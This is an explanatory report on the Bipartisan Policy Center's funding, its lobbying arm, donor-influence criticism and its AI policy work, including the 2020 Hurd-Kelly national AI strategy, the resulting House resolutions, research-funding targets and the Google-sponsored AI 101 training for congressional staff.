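# The Bipartisan Policy Center's work on AI policy and its AI resources for Congress

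## What the Bipartisan Policy Center is and who pays for it

The Bipartisan Policy Center (the Center) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that drafts policy proposals meant to win votes from both Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Four former US Senate majority leaders founded it in 2007: Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole, and Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell. Its subjects include energy, health, housing, immigration and the economy. Its work on artificial intelligence dates back to at least 2020, when it developed a national AI strategy with Representatives Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat.

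The National Commission on Energy Policy began bringing the two parties together on energy law in 2002, before the Bipartisan Policy Center existed. According to *Democracy depends on bipartisanship*, a short history on the center's website, the commission's success led to plans for something larger.

A typical project starts with a task force. The Center recruits former members of Congress and former officials from both parties, adds people from business, labour, universities and advocacy groups, and has them negotiate a text that they can all accept. It then publishes the text and promotes it at events and in congressional hearings, and a separate lobbying organisation, BPC Action, takes the proposals to Congress. *Bipartisan Policy Center*, a page by the Hewlett Foundation, one of the Center's main donors, mentions a further step that many research institutes leave out, testing whether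 a proposal is politically feasible. For example, in 2014 the MacArthur Foundation gave $400,000 over nine months for an immigration task force to analyse the contested parts of bills and develop consensus recommendations. The results depend heavily on who is invited, and most criticism of the Center concerns the risk that a text everyone present can accept may still be unacceptable to people who were left out.

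### Leadership, money and legal form

Jason Grumet ran the Center until January 2023. Margaret Spellings, who had been education secretary under President George W. Bush, took over that September. She signed the Center's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) as president and chief executive, together with Michele Stockwell, the president of BPC Action.

US nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the news organisation ProPublica republishes the figures. ProPublica's *Bipartisan Policy Center Inc* shows revenue of $31.2 million for 2023, 91% of it from contributions, and expenses of $36.4 million. The data service Impala's *Bipartisan Policy Center Inc* lists revenue of $37.8 million and expenses of $35.4 million for 2024. The BPC Action columns below come from ProPublica's *Bipartisan Policy Center Action Inc*.

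| Year | Center: revenue | Center: expenses | BPC Action: revenue | BPC Action: expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $22.6m | $21.7m | $3.4m | $2.4m |
| 2020 | $27.5m | $22.8m | $3.6m | $2.9m |
| 2021 | $44.9m | $26.8m | $6.0m | $4.1m |
| 2022 | $28.1m | $32.2m | $4.3m | $5.4m |
| 2023 | $31.2m | $36.4m | $4.7m | $4.7m |
| 2024 | $37.8m | $35.4m | $4.9m | $4.9m |

The Center's spending grew by about two thirds between 2019 and 2023. Its deficits in 2022 and 2023 were probably less serious than they look. They followed a surplus of $18.1 million in 2021, and nonprofits often have to record all the income from a multi-year grant in the year the donor pledges it, so the grant's later years show costs without income.

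The two organisations exist because tax law treats research and lobbying differently. The Center is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may not make up a substantial part of its work. If a charity chooses to have the IRS measure its lobbying by spending, the limit rises with its budget, up to $1 million a year. Lobbying is defined fairly narrowly, roughly as urging legislators or the public to support or oppose specific legislation. A study that sets out the facts fully and fairly can end in a recommendation without counting towards the limit, which is why a charity can publish legislative proposals.

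BPC Action is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and do some electoral work, provided that electoral work is not its main activity. Donations to it are not tax-deductible. The climate news site DeSmog, in its profile *Bipartisan Policy Center*, wrongly calls it a political action committee, which is a fund for spending on elections. The profile also quotes the Center's 2011 annual report, written when BPC Action was called the Bipartisan Policy Center Advocacy Network (BPCAN), on the roles of the two organisations: "BPC impacts the public dialogue and then BPCAN influences the policy outcomes."

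DeSmog, using data from the research group OpenSecrets, reports that BPC Action spent $1.4 million on lobbying in 2016 and $2.0 million in 2020. The 2020 figure was about 70% of everything BPC Action spent that year. In a disclosure filed on April 20, 2026, Bipartisan Policy Center Action (2026) reported $550,000 in lobbying expenses. Such reports are quarterly, so the current rate is about $2.2 million a year. These figures cover every subject on which BPC Action lobbies and don't show how much went to AI.

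The Center and BPC Action are separate more in law and finances than in practice. In 2023 Stockwell received $361,372 from BPC Action and $19,020 from the Center. William Hoagland, a senior vice president, received about three quarters of his pay from the Center and the rest from BPC Action. The two organizations also share a chief financial officer. Such arrangements are common in Washington and lawful as long as each organization pays for its own share of the work. But because of this overlap, anyone who wants to know what the Center achieved in Congress has to look at both.

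### Where AI sits in the organisation

The Technology Project, the Center's programme on digital policy, first handled its AI work. The project appears never to have been among the Center's larger ones. The Center's tax returns for 2020 and 2023 list directors for energy, economic policy, housing and health among its officers and best-paid staff, but none for technology. This is only a rough sign of size, because the lists leave out lower-paid staff.

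The Center's AI work has since moved, and its AI material now appears mostly under energy and under human capital, the programme that covers education and the workforce. By February 2025 the Center had a Director of AI and Energy Technology Policy, Tanya Das. It is unclear whether the Technology Project has formally closed. The project is missing from the website's menu, but this is weak evidence because think tanks often rearrange their websites.

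### The donors and the dispute of 2013

The Center's total income is easier to find than its sources. The law does not require either organisation to name its donors publicly. The Center lists supporters in its annual reports, and outsiders have compiled amounts from the tax returns of foundations that gave. DeSmog has the longest such tally, though it has not verified all of it. It lists the Hewlett Foundation as the largest donor, at $12.6 million, followed by the MacArthur Foundation at $6.6 million and the Democracy Fund at $4.6 million. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, gave $1.0 million, America's Natural Gas Alliance $625,000 and Exxon Mobil $590,000.

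The tally adds up to $50.1 million, but the Center reported $169 million in contributions for 2013 to 2020 alone, so most of the money is missing from it. The tally probably understates corporate giving in particular, because it is built on public returns that list grants, which foundations and trade associations file but companies do not. No large technology company appears in it, although corporate sponsors supported the Center's 2020 white papers on AI and Google sponsored AI 101, the Center's training programme for congressional staff.

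Critics attacked the Center's corporate funding in the summer of 2013. Ken Silverstein, an investigative journalist, wrote in an essay for Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics (2013) that the Bipartisan Policy Center "routinely advocates, under the guise of independent scholarship, for policies that benefit its donors". His main example was a February 2013 energy report with more than fifty recommendations, including that Congress open more of the eastern Gulf of Mexico to oil and gas exploration and that the Interior Department speed up leasing off the Atlantic coast. BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were among the Center's funders, and the report's chief outside consultant was a lobbyist whose major clients included ExxonMobil. Silverstein also objected to how the press described people from the Center. When former senator Byron Dorgan argued for leaving natural gas exports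 to the market, Politico identified him as co-chairman of the Center's energy project but did not mention that he also co-chaired a law firm's lobbying practice.

A month later, the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar charge about banking. According to its *Bipartisan Policy Center’s Financial Policy Initiative Dominated by Individuals Tied to Big* (2013), the American Bankers Association and Citigroup became supporters of the Center in 2012, and the Center's financial policy initiative, dominated by people with links to large banks, later made recommendations that suited them.

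The Center's energy spokeswoman told Silverstein that most of its funding came from philanthropies, and that foundations generally paid for specific projects while corporate money supported general operations. DePillis (2013) reported a fuller reply from Grumet in the Washington Post article *Critics question the impartiality of nonprofit*. He said that a California foundation had paid for the financial initiative and that the two banking donors provided less than 2% of the Center's funding. "We don't believe there is such a thing as purity or objectivity," he said, and he thought it fanciful to suppose that anyone writes a $100,000 cheque without caring about the issues. He argued that the Center takes money from many sides and discloses its donors, so that their interests collide and the result makes some sense to everyone.

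The 2% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because on the Center's 2013 revenue of $22.4 million it allows for up to about $450,000, more than the MacArthur Foundation's grant for the nine months of the immigration task force. Money for general operations also pays the salaries and rent on which every project depends. Silverstein's essay and Public Citizen's announcement show that the Center's recommendations matched what its donors wanted, but not that any recommendation changed because of a donor. Former senators from oil states might well have favoured drilling without Chevron's support. The tax returns slightly weaken Silverstein's claim that Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council, the only environmentalist in the energy project, was window dressing. They list Cavanagh as a director of both the Center and BPC Action in 2013, and he still held both seats ten years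 later.

Better evidence comes from two academics DePillis quotes, both of whom had taken part in the financial initiative. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, resigned from it. He said that its members came from both parties, but that the division that mattered in finance was between the industry and those who wanted to reform it, and that the people he dealt with were "professionally engaged in serving the financial services industry". Thomas Jackson, a former president of the University of Rochester, worked on a paper about resolving failed banks and never felt that anyone resisted his ideas for a client's sake. Both accounts can be true because they describe different working groups. Coffee had also been content with an earlier Center project on capital markets, whose members were all academics. This suggests that the choice of members shaped the outcome more than the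 Center's overall funding did. It also matters for AI, where conflicts such as the one between developers and those who want to regulate them do not closely follow party lines, so having one Republican and one Democrat in every group would do little to guarantee balance.

### Nvidia and the electricity report

The clearest example from the Center's AI work is the February 2025 report *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025). Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips on which AI systems run, paid for it. The acknowledgements thank the company "for providing funding to write this report" but give no amount. The report also discloses that Jonathan Koomey, its lead author and the head of a consultancy, had funding for related projects from AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, among others. Two BPC Action staff members contributed to the report. Nvidia's funding differs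 from the arrangement the Center's spokeswoman described in 2013, because the company paid for a specific piece of research on a subject in which it had a direct commercial interest.

The report finds no evidence that the country as a whole had recently seen the explosion in electricity demand that many headlines attributed to data centers, and to AI in particular. National electricity use was lower in 2023 than in 2022. The report also compiles forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators, which together covered about three quarters of US generation. In 2023 they expected demand to grow about 26% by 2033, far more than they had expected in earlier years, although their past forecasts had typically been too high. Some utilities expected much faster growth. Georgia Power projected growth of about 75%, and Dominion Energy, whose territory includes the data centers of northern Virginia, projected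 a rise of more than 50% in peak load. According to the report, developers often approach several utilities about a single project, so adding up proposals can count the same data center more than once.

The report then compares data centers with other sources of growth in electricity use. It combines the Electric Power Research Institute's highest projection, in which data centers grow from about 2% of US electricity use in 2020 to about 8% in 2030, with a scenario in which vehicles, heating and industry switch to electricity quickly. Data centers account for 25% of the total growth. The report presents this as a bounding case because the data center projection is at the high end.

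It is a bound on one side only, because the 25% is a share of total growth, and the scenario's fast electrification makes that total large. The report's rounded figures imply that total electricity use would rise by roughly a third over the decade. If growth from everything other than data centers were half what the scenario assumes, the same data centers would account for about 40% of the increase. The conclusion that other sources will probably be bigger drivers in the medium to longer term therefore depends at least as much on fast electrification as on computing.

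Other analysts have focused on future demand. Resources' *The Hype on Hyperscalers* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that demand could increase dramatically, though by a highly uncertain amount. The Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* later modelled a scenario in which data center demand grows 30% faster than in the firm's 2025 outlook. Neither contradicts what Koomey and colleagues found about the years up to 2023, but their national data end that year and provide little information about a building boom that was only beginning.

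It is unclear whether Nvidia's money shaped the findings. The message that AI is not overwhelming the grid is convenient for a company that sells the chips. Less conveniently, the report describes the industry's growth projections as aggressive and dependent on whether businesses earn a return on AI and whether users' doubts about its reliability can be overcome. Koomey's views were also already known. The endnotes cite his 2002 work on the poor record of long-range energy forecasts and his 2008 work on the electricity use of data centers, both long before the present boom. A funder who wanted a sceptical treatment of alarming forecasts would only have needed to pay for his time, not to influence his conclusions. The acknowledgements do not record who proposed the topic or chose the author.

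## The 2020 national AI strategy written with Will Hurd and Robin Kelly

In October 2019 the Center began its first AI project, a national strategy for Congress, with Hurd and Kelly. Nine companies helped pay for it. In 2018 Hurd had chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, and Kelly had been its senior Democrat. They held a series of hearings on AI and then published a paper, *Rise of the Machines*, which concluded that the United States could not keep its lead without political leadership from both Congress and the executive branch.

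President Obama's administration had published a research plan for AI in 2016, and President Trump had signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019. Hurd, Kelly and the Center wanted to add a list of actions Congress could take. The Center's announcement, *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*, set four aims: keeping the US lead in research and adoption, regulating for fairness and privacy without stifling innovation, training a skilled workforce, and promoting norms that protect economic and national security.

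### Who took part and who paid

The Center presented the finished strategy on August 25, 2020, at an online event whose transcript it published as *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020). Grumet said at the event that the project had held about half a dozen meetings and heard from more than 80 organisations and individuals. The project produced four papers. The Center wrote the workforce and ethics papers by itself. It wrote the national security paper with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the research paper with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specialises in defence.

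The Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* thanks nine sponsors, without giving amounts: Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. It also names 86 people who supplied information or comments, and notes that they did not necessarily endorse the findings. Thirteen of them worked for a sponsor. Google and IBM, which were not sponsors, each had four people on the list. The list also includes critics of the industry, among them three people from the AI Now Institute and one from the American Civil Liberties Union. Nobody on it came from a trade union, which is surprising because the project's first paper was about workers.

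Some sponsors had an obvious interest in the results. Palantir sells software to military and intelligence agencies, and Amazon rents out computing power. The papers called for wider use of AI in defence and for more computing power for researchers. But universities and a government commission were asking for much the same things at the time, so the match between the sponsors' interests and the recommendations is only weak evidence that the money influenced the papers.

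### The four papers

*AI and the Workforce* came out first, on July 23, 2020. It has five principles: lead in AI while including groups that earlier technologies left behind, close the shortage of AI specialists, prepare everyone else for jobs that AI complements, modernise schools and colleges, and support learning throughout working life. The Center treated each job as a set of tasks and expected AI to take over the routine ones. It cited a Brookings Institution estimate that about a quarter of US jobs (some 36 million) would be highly exposed to automation by 2030. It also thought machines were less likely to take over creative thinking and problem-solving, a judgement that has held up poorly since language models arrived.

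Of the paper's 25 recommendations, three would have changed who pays for training:

- Congress should let people use Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from low-income families, for good job-training programmes as well as degrees.
- Congress should set up Lifelong Learning Accounts, which work like retirement accounts. A worker pays in, the employer matches the contribution up to a cap, and the worker spends the money on training. Several states and cities had tried such accounts, but budget shortfalls had brought the schemes to a halt.
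- Congress should consider a tax credit for employers who train their staff, because the tax code treated spending on equipment and research more generously than spending on skills.

Most of the other recommendations are milder. About half of the 25 call for studying, reviewing, assessing, considering or encouraging something, and none specifies an amount of money. The Center also softened one of the boldest after publication. The July paper calls for expanding Pell Grants, while the version on the Center's website calls only for a pilot programme.

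The security paper followed. According to CSET, its principles were to build defence systems that people can trust and work alongside, stay close to allies while cooperating selectively with Russia and China, improve the measurement of other countries' AI sectors, invest in research and testing, and keep sensitive AI technology from China through export and investment controls. The controls had to be "carefully targeted and strictly enforced". Targeting matters because broad controls would also cost American companies sales and cut researchers off from useful partners. The press release, *New Report Calls for Prioritizing National Security in AI Development*, mentioned strict enforcement but not targeting.

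CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* compared controls on software, algorithms, data sets, chips and chipmaking machines, and concluded that the machines were likely to be a highly effective point of control. The resolution that Hurd and Kelly later drafted mentions the same machines. It also proposes that agencies give AI only non-critical tasks until it is reliable enough for critical ones, and that the United States set up crisis communications with China and Russia to reduce the risk that AI systems cause an accidental escalation.

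In the research paper *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, the Center and CNAS put federal spending on AI research and development at about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, made up of $4 billion for unclassified defence work and a request of nearly $1 billion for everything else. They recommended doubling AI research spending immediately and raising it to $25 billion a year by fiscal year 2025, a fivefold increase in five years, or about 38% a year. They called this target "realistic and doable" because it equalled about 19% of the whole federal research budget for 2020. They also wanted that budget to grow from around 0.7% of GDP to 1.2%, so that AI would not take money from other sciences.

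The paper's six principles also cover computing capacity, incentives for private research, international cooperation, recruitment of technical staff into government, and standards. Its third recommendation was for Congress to convene a task force to set up a "National Compute and Data Resource". Training AI systems was becoming so expensive that academics were falling behind companies, and a shared pool of government computers and data would let academics keep doing basic research. The Center and CNAS credited this idea to Stanford University's Human-Centered AI Institute and the leaders of 22 universities, who had called for such a task force in March 2020.

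*AI and Ethics* came out on the day of the August event. Its principles are to fund research on bias, fairness and privacy, encourage a more diverse AI workforce, develop voluntary standards, regulate according to risk and through existing rules where possible, and take account of AI when writing privacy law. Its main example is a system that helps a hospital allocate treatment. Such a system could save lives, but it could pick up human prejudices from its training data and worsen the care of patients who already fare badly.

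The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, responded to the paper in *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020). EPIC listed the paper's main proposals as a federal data privacy law, money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop optional technical standards, and the public release of benchmark datasets. EPIC also wanted a privacy law, but it recommended a mandatory baseline for standards.

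EPIC's one-paragraph post does not argue the point, but the disagreement is real. Voluntary standards bind only the companies that adopt them, and the developer of a badly biased hospital system may be the least likely to do so. But a legal requirement needs something that a regulator can measure, and the Center's own research paper described the available AI tests as ranging from "vague and conceptual" to mature. Hurd offered another defence at the August event. He said the first job was to enforce existing law, which bars algorithms as well as bank tellers from discriminating when issuing a home loan. However, a rejected applicant can rarely tell that an algorithm discriminated, and mandatory testing would help produce the evidence that enforcement needs. The Center returned to this problem in its later work on impact assessments.

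### Two resolutions

Hurd and Kelly turned the papers into a resolution instead of a bill. Hurd explained at the August event that a bill would have to get past each of the many committees with a claim on AI, while a resolution could set a broad direction. Later Congresses could turn individual recommendations into law. When he asked congressional staff in the audience to sign up their bosses as cosponsors, Grumet replied, "We are a 501 C3 organization, but I thank you for that opportunity." Tax law restricts lobbying by charities, and Hurd's appeal came close to it. BPC Action, which did not face that restriction, applauded the resolution in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on the day Hurd introduced it.

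That day was September 16, 2020. The measure, H.Con.Res.116, was a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must adopt. ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* (2020) lists 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans. The House referred it to six committees, and it never left committee.

Time was short because Hurd was retiring from Congress at the end of the term. On December 4 he introduced a second version, H.Res.1250, which needed only the House's approval. Four days later Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to take it from the six committees and consider it immediately. The Congressional Record (2020) shows that nobody objected, and the House adopted it without a recorded vote. News reports correctly called the adoption unanimous, but that means only that no member present objected.

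H.Res.1250 is the weakest form of sense-of-Congress resolution because it expresses the opinion of only one chamber. Such a resolution does not go to the Senate or the president, changes no law and provides no money. In *Hurd and Kelly's national AI strategy resolution passes House*, written for the news site FedScoop, Nyczepir mistakenly reported that the Senate had yet to take it up. The Center itself mislabeled it as "concurrent resolution H.Res.1250" in comments to NIST.

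FedScoop also reported that the resolution contained 78 actions. They covered the same four areas as the papers and ranged from funding technology education to expanding rural broadband, opening the Energy Department's supercomputers to more academics and reviewing which existing laws apply to AI. The figure probably refers to the recommendations in the papers, because the adopted text has only about 50 proposals, even counting every sub-clause separately. Hurd spoke of "80-plus recommendations" that September, according to FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020). He hoped to turn them into bills as narrow as possible, since such bills pass more easily.

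The proposals were weaker in the resolution than in the papers. The table compares the papers with a draft of H.Con.Res.116 dated September 3 and with the text the House adopted.

| Subject | Papers, July–August 2020 | Draft, September 2020 | H.Res.1250, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants for job training | Expand eligibility, later softened to a pilot | Create a pilot | Not mentioned |
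| Privacy | Pass a federal privacy law | "Enact" privacy legislation | "Advance" privacy reforms |
| AI research money | Double at once, $25 billion a year by 2025 | Increase, no figure | Increase, no figure |
| Shared computing | Convene a task force to establish it | Consider establishing it | Consider establishing it |
| Export controls | Targeted controls, strictly enforced | Work with allies to prevent misuse of AI | Work with allies to prevent misuse of AI |

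Both versions of the resolution call export controls an important tool, but only in the findings that precede the proposals. In at least one addition, the December text says federal agencies should develop policies to identify the data used to train the algorithms they rely on.

This softening is normal under unanimous consent, because any single member could have stopped the resolution by objecting. It also makes the adoption weaker evidence of agreement between the parties. Members of both parties could accept "increase investments" without agreeing on an amount, and the text no longer included the details about money and legal duties that usually sink legislation.

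Kelly told the House that the resolution was "born out of" the 2018 hearings and was the culmination of more than a year's work with the Center, according to the Congressional Record's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020). CSET also traced the resolution to the Center's project in *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals* (2020).

### Research money, from the paper to the budget

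On the day it adopted H.Res.1250, the House also approved a measure with legal force, the annual defence bill, which contained the National AI Initiative Act. According to CSET's roundup, the House vote was 335 to 78, and the Senate vote three days later was 84 to 13. Trump vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. The Act created a White House office for AI, a committee to coordinate the agencies, a panel of outside advisers and a task force on a national computing resource for AI research. It also authorised billions of dollars for AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and NIST. An authorisation permits spending up to a certain amount, but the money has to come from a separate appropriations law.

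On computing, the Act is closer to the Center's paper than the resolution is, since Congress created the task force that the paper had recommended. The resolution cannot have caused this, because the House adopted it on the day it voted on the finished defence bill. The papers might have helped, since they appeared while Congress was still working on that bill. But National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020) reported that the House version already contained several AI amendments when the first paper came out. A day earlier, a Senate committee had approved a separate bill to put $1.25 billion over five years into an AI research programme at NIST.

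Several others had already asked for the money. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to recommend policy. In April 2020 NSCAI called for immediately doubling non-defence AI research spending to $2 billion, and the White House was proposing similar growth. The Center and CNAS acknowledged this in their first recommendation, which was for Congress to "adopt the NSCAI and White House recommendations".

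The groups also shared people. Schmidt opened the Center's August event and called NSCAI's recommendations "very similar" to the Center's. He noted that two of his commissioners, Jason Matheny and Robert Work, had ties to CSET and CNAS, and said the agreement showed either "common wisdom or common delusion", though he hoped it was wisdom. He also thought too few people were having this conversation. Agreement among the Center, its two partners and NSCAI is therefore weaker support for the proposals than four independent conclusions would have been. The agreement also makes the Center's influence on the Act nearly impossible to isolate.

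The $25 billion target was well above what NSCAI had asked for in 2020, but NSCAI soon raised its figure. *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the targets in NSCAI's 2021 final report with what followed.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Center and CNAS, base for 2020 | about $5 billion | Defence and non-defence |
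| Center and CNAS, target for 2025 | $25 billion | Defence and non-defence |
| NSCAI, target for 2025 | $16 billion | Non-defence |
| NSCAI, target for 2026 | $32 billion | Non-defence |
| CSIS, estimated spending in 2025 | about $3.3 billion | Non-defence |

Non-defence spending reached about a fifth of NSCAI's target for 2025. The Center's target of $25 billion is harder to judge because it includes defence. To meet it, the government would have needed to spend nearly $22 billion on defence AI research, more than five times the 2020 amount. Many military programmes include AI without listing it separately, so the exact shortfall is unknown, but the government almost certainly missed the target by a wide margin.

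The $3.3 billion exceeds the $2 billion that NSCAI first requested and is more than three times the non-defence figure for 2020. Part of that growth probably comes from how the spending is counted, because the totals published by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, include projects mainly about something other than AI. NITRD's budget supplement for 2025 also lists that year's amounts as requests, so CSIS's estimate may partly reflect what agencies asked for. The Act made the comparison easier by requiring the government to report its AI research spending consistently from year to year.

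Recent White House budget requests have moved away from the other half of the recommendation, that AI should grow along with the rest of science. For fiscal year 2026, Trump proposed cutting the NSF by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, while keeping its AI and quantum funding level, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), calculated that the same budget would reduce total federal research and development funding from $192.2 billion to $181.4 billion. Even the higher amount is about 0.6% of GDP, half of what the Center and CNAS had wanted. In April 2026 the White House proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut to non-defence research, as Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. Congress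 sets the final amounts.

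## AI training and explainers for congressional staff

Most congressional staff who handle AI questions are not AI specialists. They encounter the subject through health, banking or defence bills. Hurd and Kelly's resolution similarly went to six House committees. In March 2024 the Center launched AI 101, a programme of workshops and online materials for these staff, with Google as its main funder.

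In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Samuel Hammond said that congressional staff come to him with no more direction than "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI". Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative policy staff.

Congress once had more in-house help with technology. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports at the request of committee heads, under a bipartisan board of legislators. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s. Since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has done part of the same work. According to Transformer, company-sponsored briefings fill much of the gap, with messages that suit the sponsors. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute wants a broker who can help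 legislators "understand what they're not being told", which would be hard for a course funded by a technology company to do.

### The programme

Tom Romanoff, who directed the Center's Technology Project, said in The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed ‘AI 101’ for Congress* that the Center wanted to give a base of knowledge to staff who were not necessarily working on AI legislation. The workshops would have four parts, beginning with AI fundamentals in spring 2024. The Center planned to use feedback and questions from the first session to choose the focus of later ones. A website would hold recorded workshops, reading material, new research and polls.

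In its launch statement, the Bipartisan Policy Center promised that the first workshop would cover AI literacy, the history of AI, and common terms. Participants would learn how AI, machine learning, data and big data differ. This would help them follow a hearing, but not judge whether a bill's definition of AI covers a particular product.

The Center later covered health in *AI 101*, a set of slides on the website of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). The file name suggests that they come from a 2024 meeting in Quebec. Romanoff had hoped to try state-level workshops within a year or so, and the slides suggest that the Center did take its material to state legislators. The slides describe AI as "prediction machines with a lot of data" and then turn to hospitals. Examples include IDx-DR, a system that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes and raised screening rates from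 49% to 95% of those who needed it, and Duke's Sepsis Watch, which analyses patient data every five minutes to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The slides give no error rate for either system, although the presenter may have. Legislators need error rates because a system that misses cases or raises many false alarms can do harm however many patients it screens.

Carnegie Mellon University and other universities advised on the curriculum. *Simplifying Capitol Hill*, which Monahan wrote for Carnegie Mellon, describes the university's earlier work with the Center on software for Congress. In 2023 two groups of Carnegie Mellon graduate students built a tool that uses ChatGPT's technology to search and summarise ten years of congressional bills. An analyst could ask whether a long defence bill contained anything about moving arms to Ukraine and get an answer with a link to the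 passage. Offices and committees asked for access, but Romanoff limited the trial to a few users at the Center because the tool sometimes produced made-up information. He wanted to teach people about that problem before releasing the tool more widely.

Carnegie Mellon University also has its own outreach programme with the same name, *AI 101*, which brings together unions, journalists, companies and officials. The programme's description does not mention the Center.

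### What the Center teaches

The best guide to the first workshop is a talk the Center gave on October 31, 2023, to Research!America, an alliance that campaigns for health research. The slides, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Presentation to Research America on AI* (2023), predate AI 101 by five months but have the same sections on history and on common terms and definitions.

The history section lists ten milestones, from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop to the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The list, which the Center took from a blog post, has mistakes. It dates the birth of machine learning to 1997, although the perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples, is listed under 1957. Another slide dates the launch of ChatGPT to February 2023, three months after the actual launch.

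A more serious weakness of the definitions is that the Center describes both a neural network and deep learning as a method that teaches computers to process data in a way inspired by the human brain, so a beginner can't tell them apart. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of these units.

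On one slide, the Center also lists four types of AI: reactive machines, limited memory, theory of mind and self-aware. It does not say there that the last type is speculative.

The slides on policy are better because they offer practical knowledge for someone who has to draft a bill. In October 2023 the Center counted about 43 AI bills in Congress, most on risk assessment and transparency, and more than 190 in the states, of which 29 had passed at least one chamber. It also warned that federal agencies still had no clear sense of who had authority over what.

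### Do AI systems need human input to reach decisions?

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Navigating the Future*, an explainer on AI literacy, covers what AI is, where people encounter it, how it works and whom it affects. Its explanation of how AI works begins, "AI systems require human input to reach decisions." The only other sentence is about using AI products safely, so the explanation doesn't cover training or data.

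The statement is true in the broad sense that people choose a system's training data and objective, and somebody usually starts it or gives it a task. But it is false if it means that a person takes part in each decision. The Center's own workforce explainer mentions that Visa began using AI to detect credit card fraud in 1993, and a fraud detector would be useless if an employee had to review every payment.

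The Center had been more accurate a few years earlier. Its *Advancing AI*, from about 2021, gave the definition of AI that Congress wrote into the defence act for fiscal year 2019. That definition includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight".

AI agents have also made the newer statement less accurate, because they take a goal from a person and then choose and carry out many of the steps themselves. Staff who believe that a person is behind every AI decision may see no need for a law that requires human review. Some have little chance to correct this impression at work. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most*, reported that Senate offices could use chatbots like ChatGPT but had no authorisation for the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on regulation. It would be more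 accurate to say that people design AI systems and set their goals, but many systems then decide individual cases on their own.

### The workforce explainer

The Bipartisan Policy Center's explainer on AI and jobs, which came out after the Census Bureau's late 2023 survey, is more careful. The Center interviewed and convened people from business, labour, civil society and universities. Labour had not taken part in 2020.

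Nearly all the experts agreed that AI would disrupt some jobs, but they disagreed about how many. More of them worried about the short term than about permanent unemployment, since earlier technologies had created jobs as well as destroyed them. Others feared that AI would eliminate the entry-level office jobs that help young workers advance. The experts also disagreed about how AI would affect inequality. Automating part of a radiologist's work could make care cheaper and let nurse practitioners do more, but employers might keep the gains while workers lost bargaining power.

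The Center cited productivity studies of taxi drivers, call centers and writing in which the less productive workers gained most from AI. It also cited a study of consultants in which AI worsened performance on some tasks. Sceptics replied that such studies cover narrow tasks over short periods. Optimists thought the same studies might understate the gains, because businesses had not yet reorganised around AI.

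The Center presents these disagreements fairly, but staff can't weigh them properly. The conversations took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Center therefore attributes views to "an economist" or "some experts", so staff can't tell whether a forecast came from an employer, a union or someone with no stake in it.

The Census Bureau's survey was also about three years old by late 2026, too old to show current AI use. It found that 3.9% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services, with rates ranging from 1.2% in construction to 13.8% in the information industry. The Center warned that these figures understated AI's importance, because the firms that had adopted it probably employed a much larger share of workers.

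### Google's sponsorship

In its launch statement, the Bipartisan Policy Center disclosed the sponsorship and that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sat on its President's Council. The Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists eight donors that gave $1 million or more that year, and Google is the only company among them. Amazon gave between $500,000 and $1 million, and OpenAI between $10,000 and $25,000. These ranges cover all of a donor's gifts to the Center, so they do not show what AI 101 cost.

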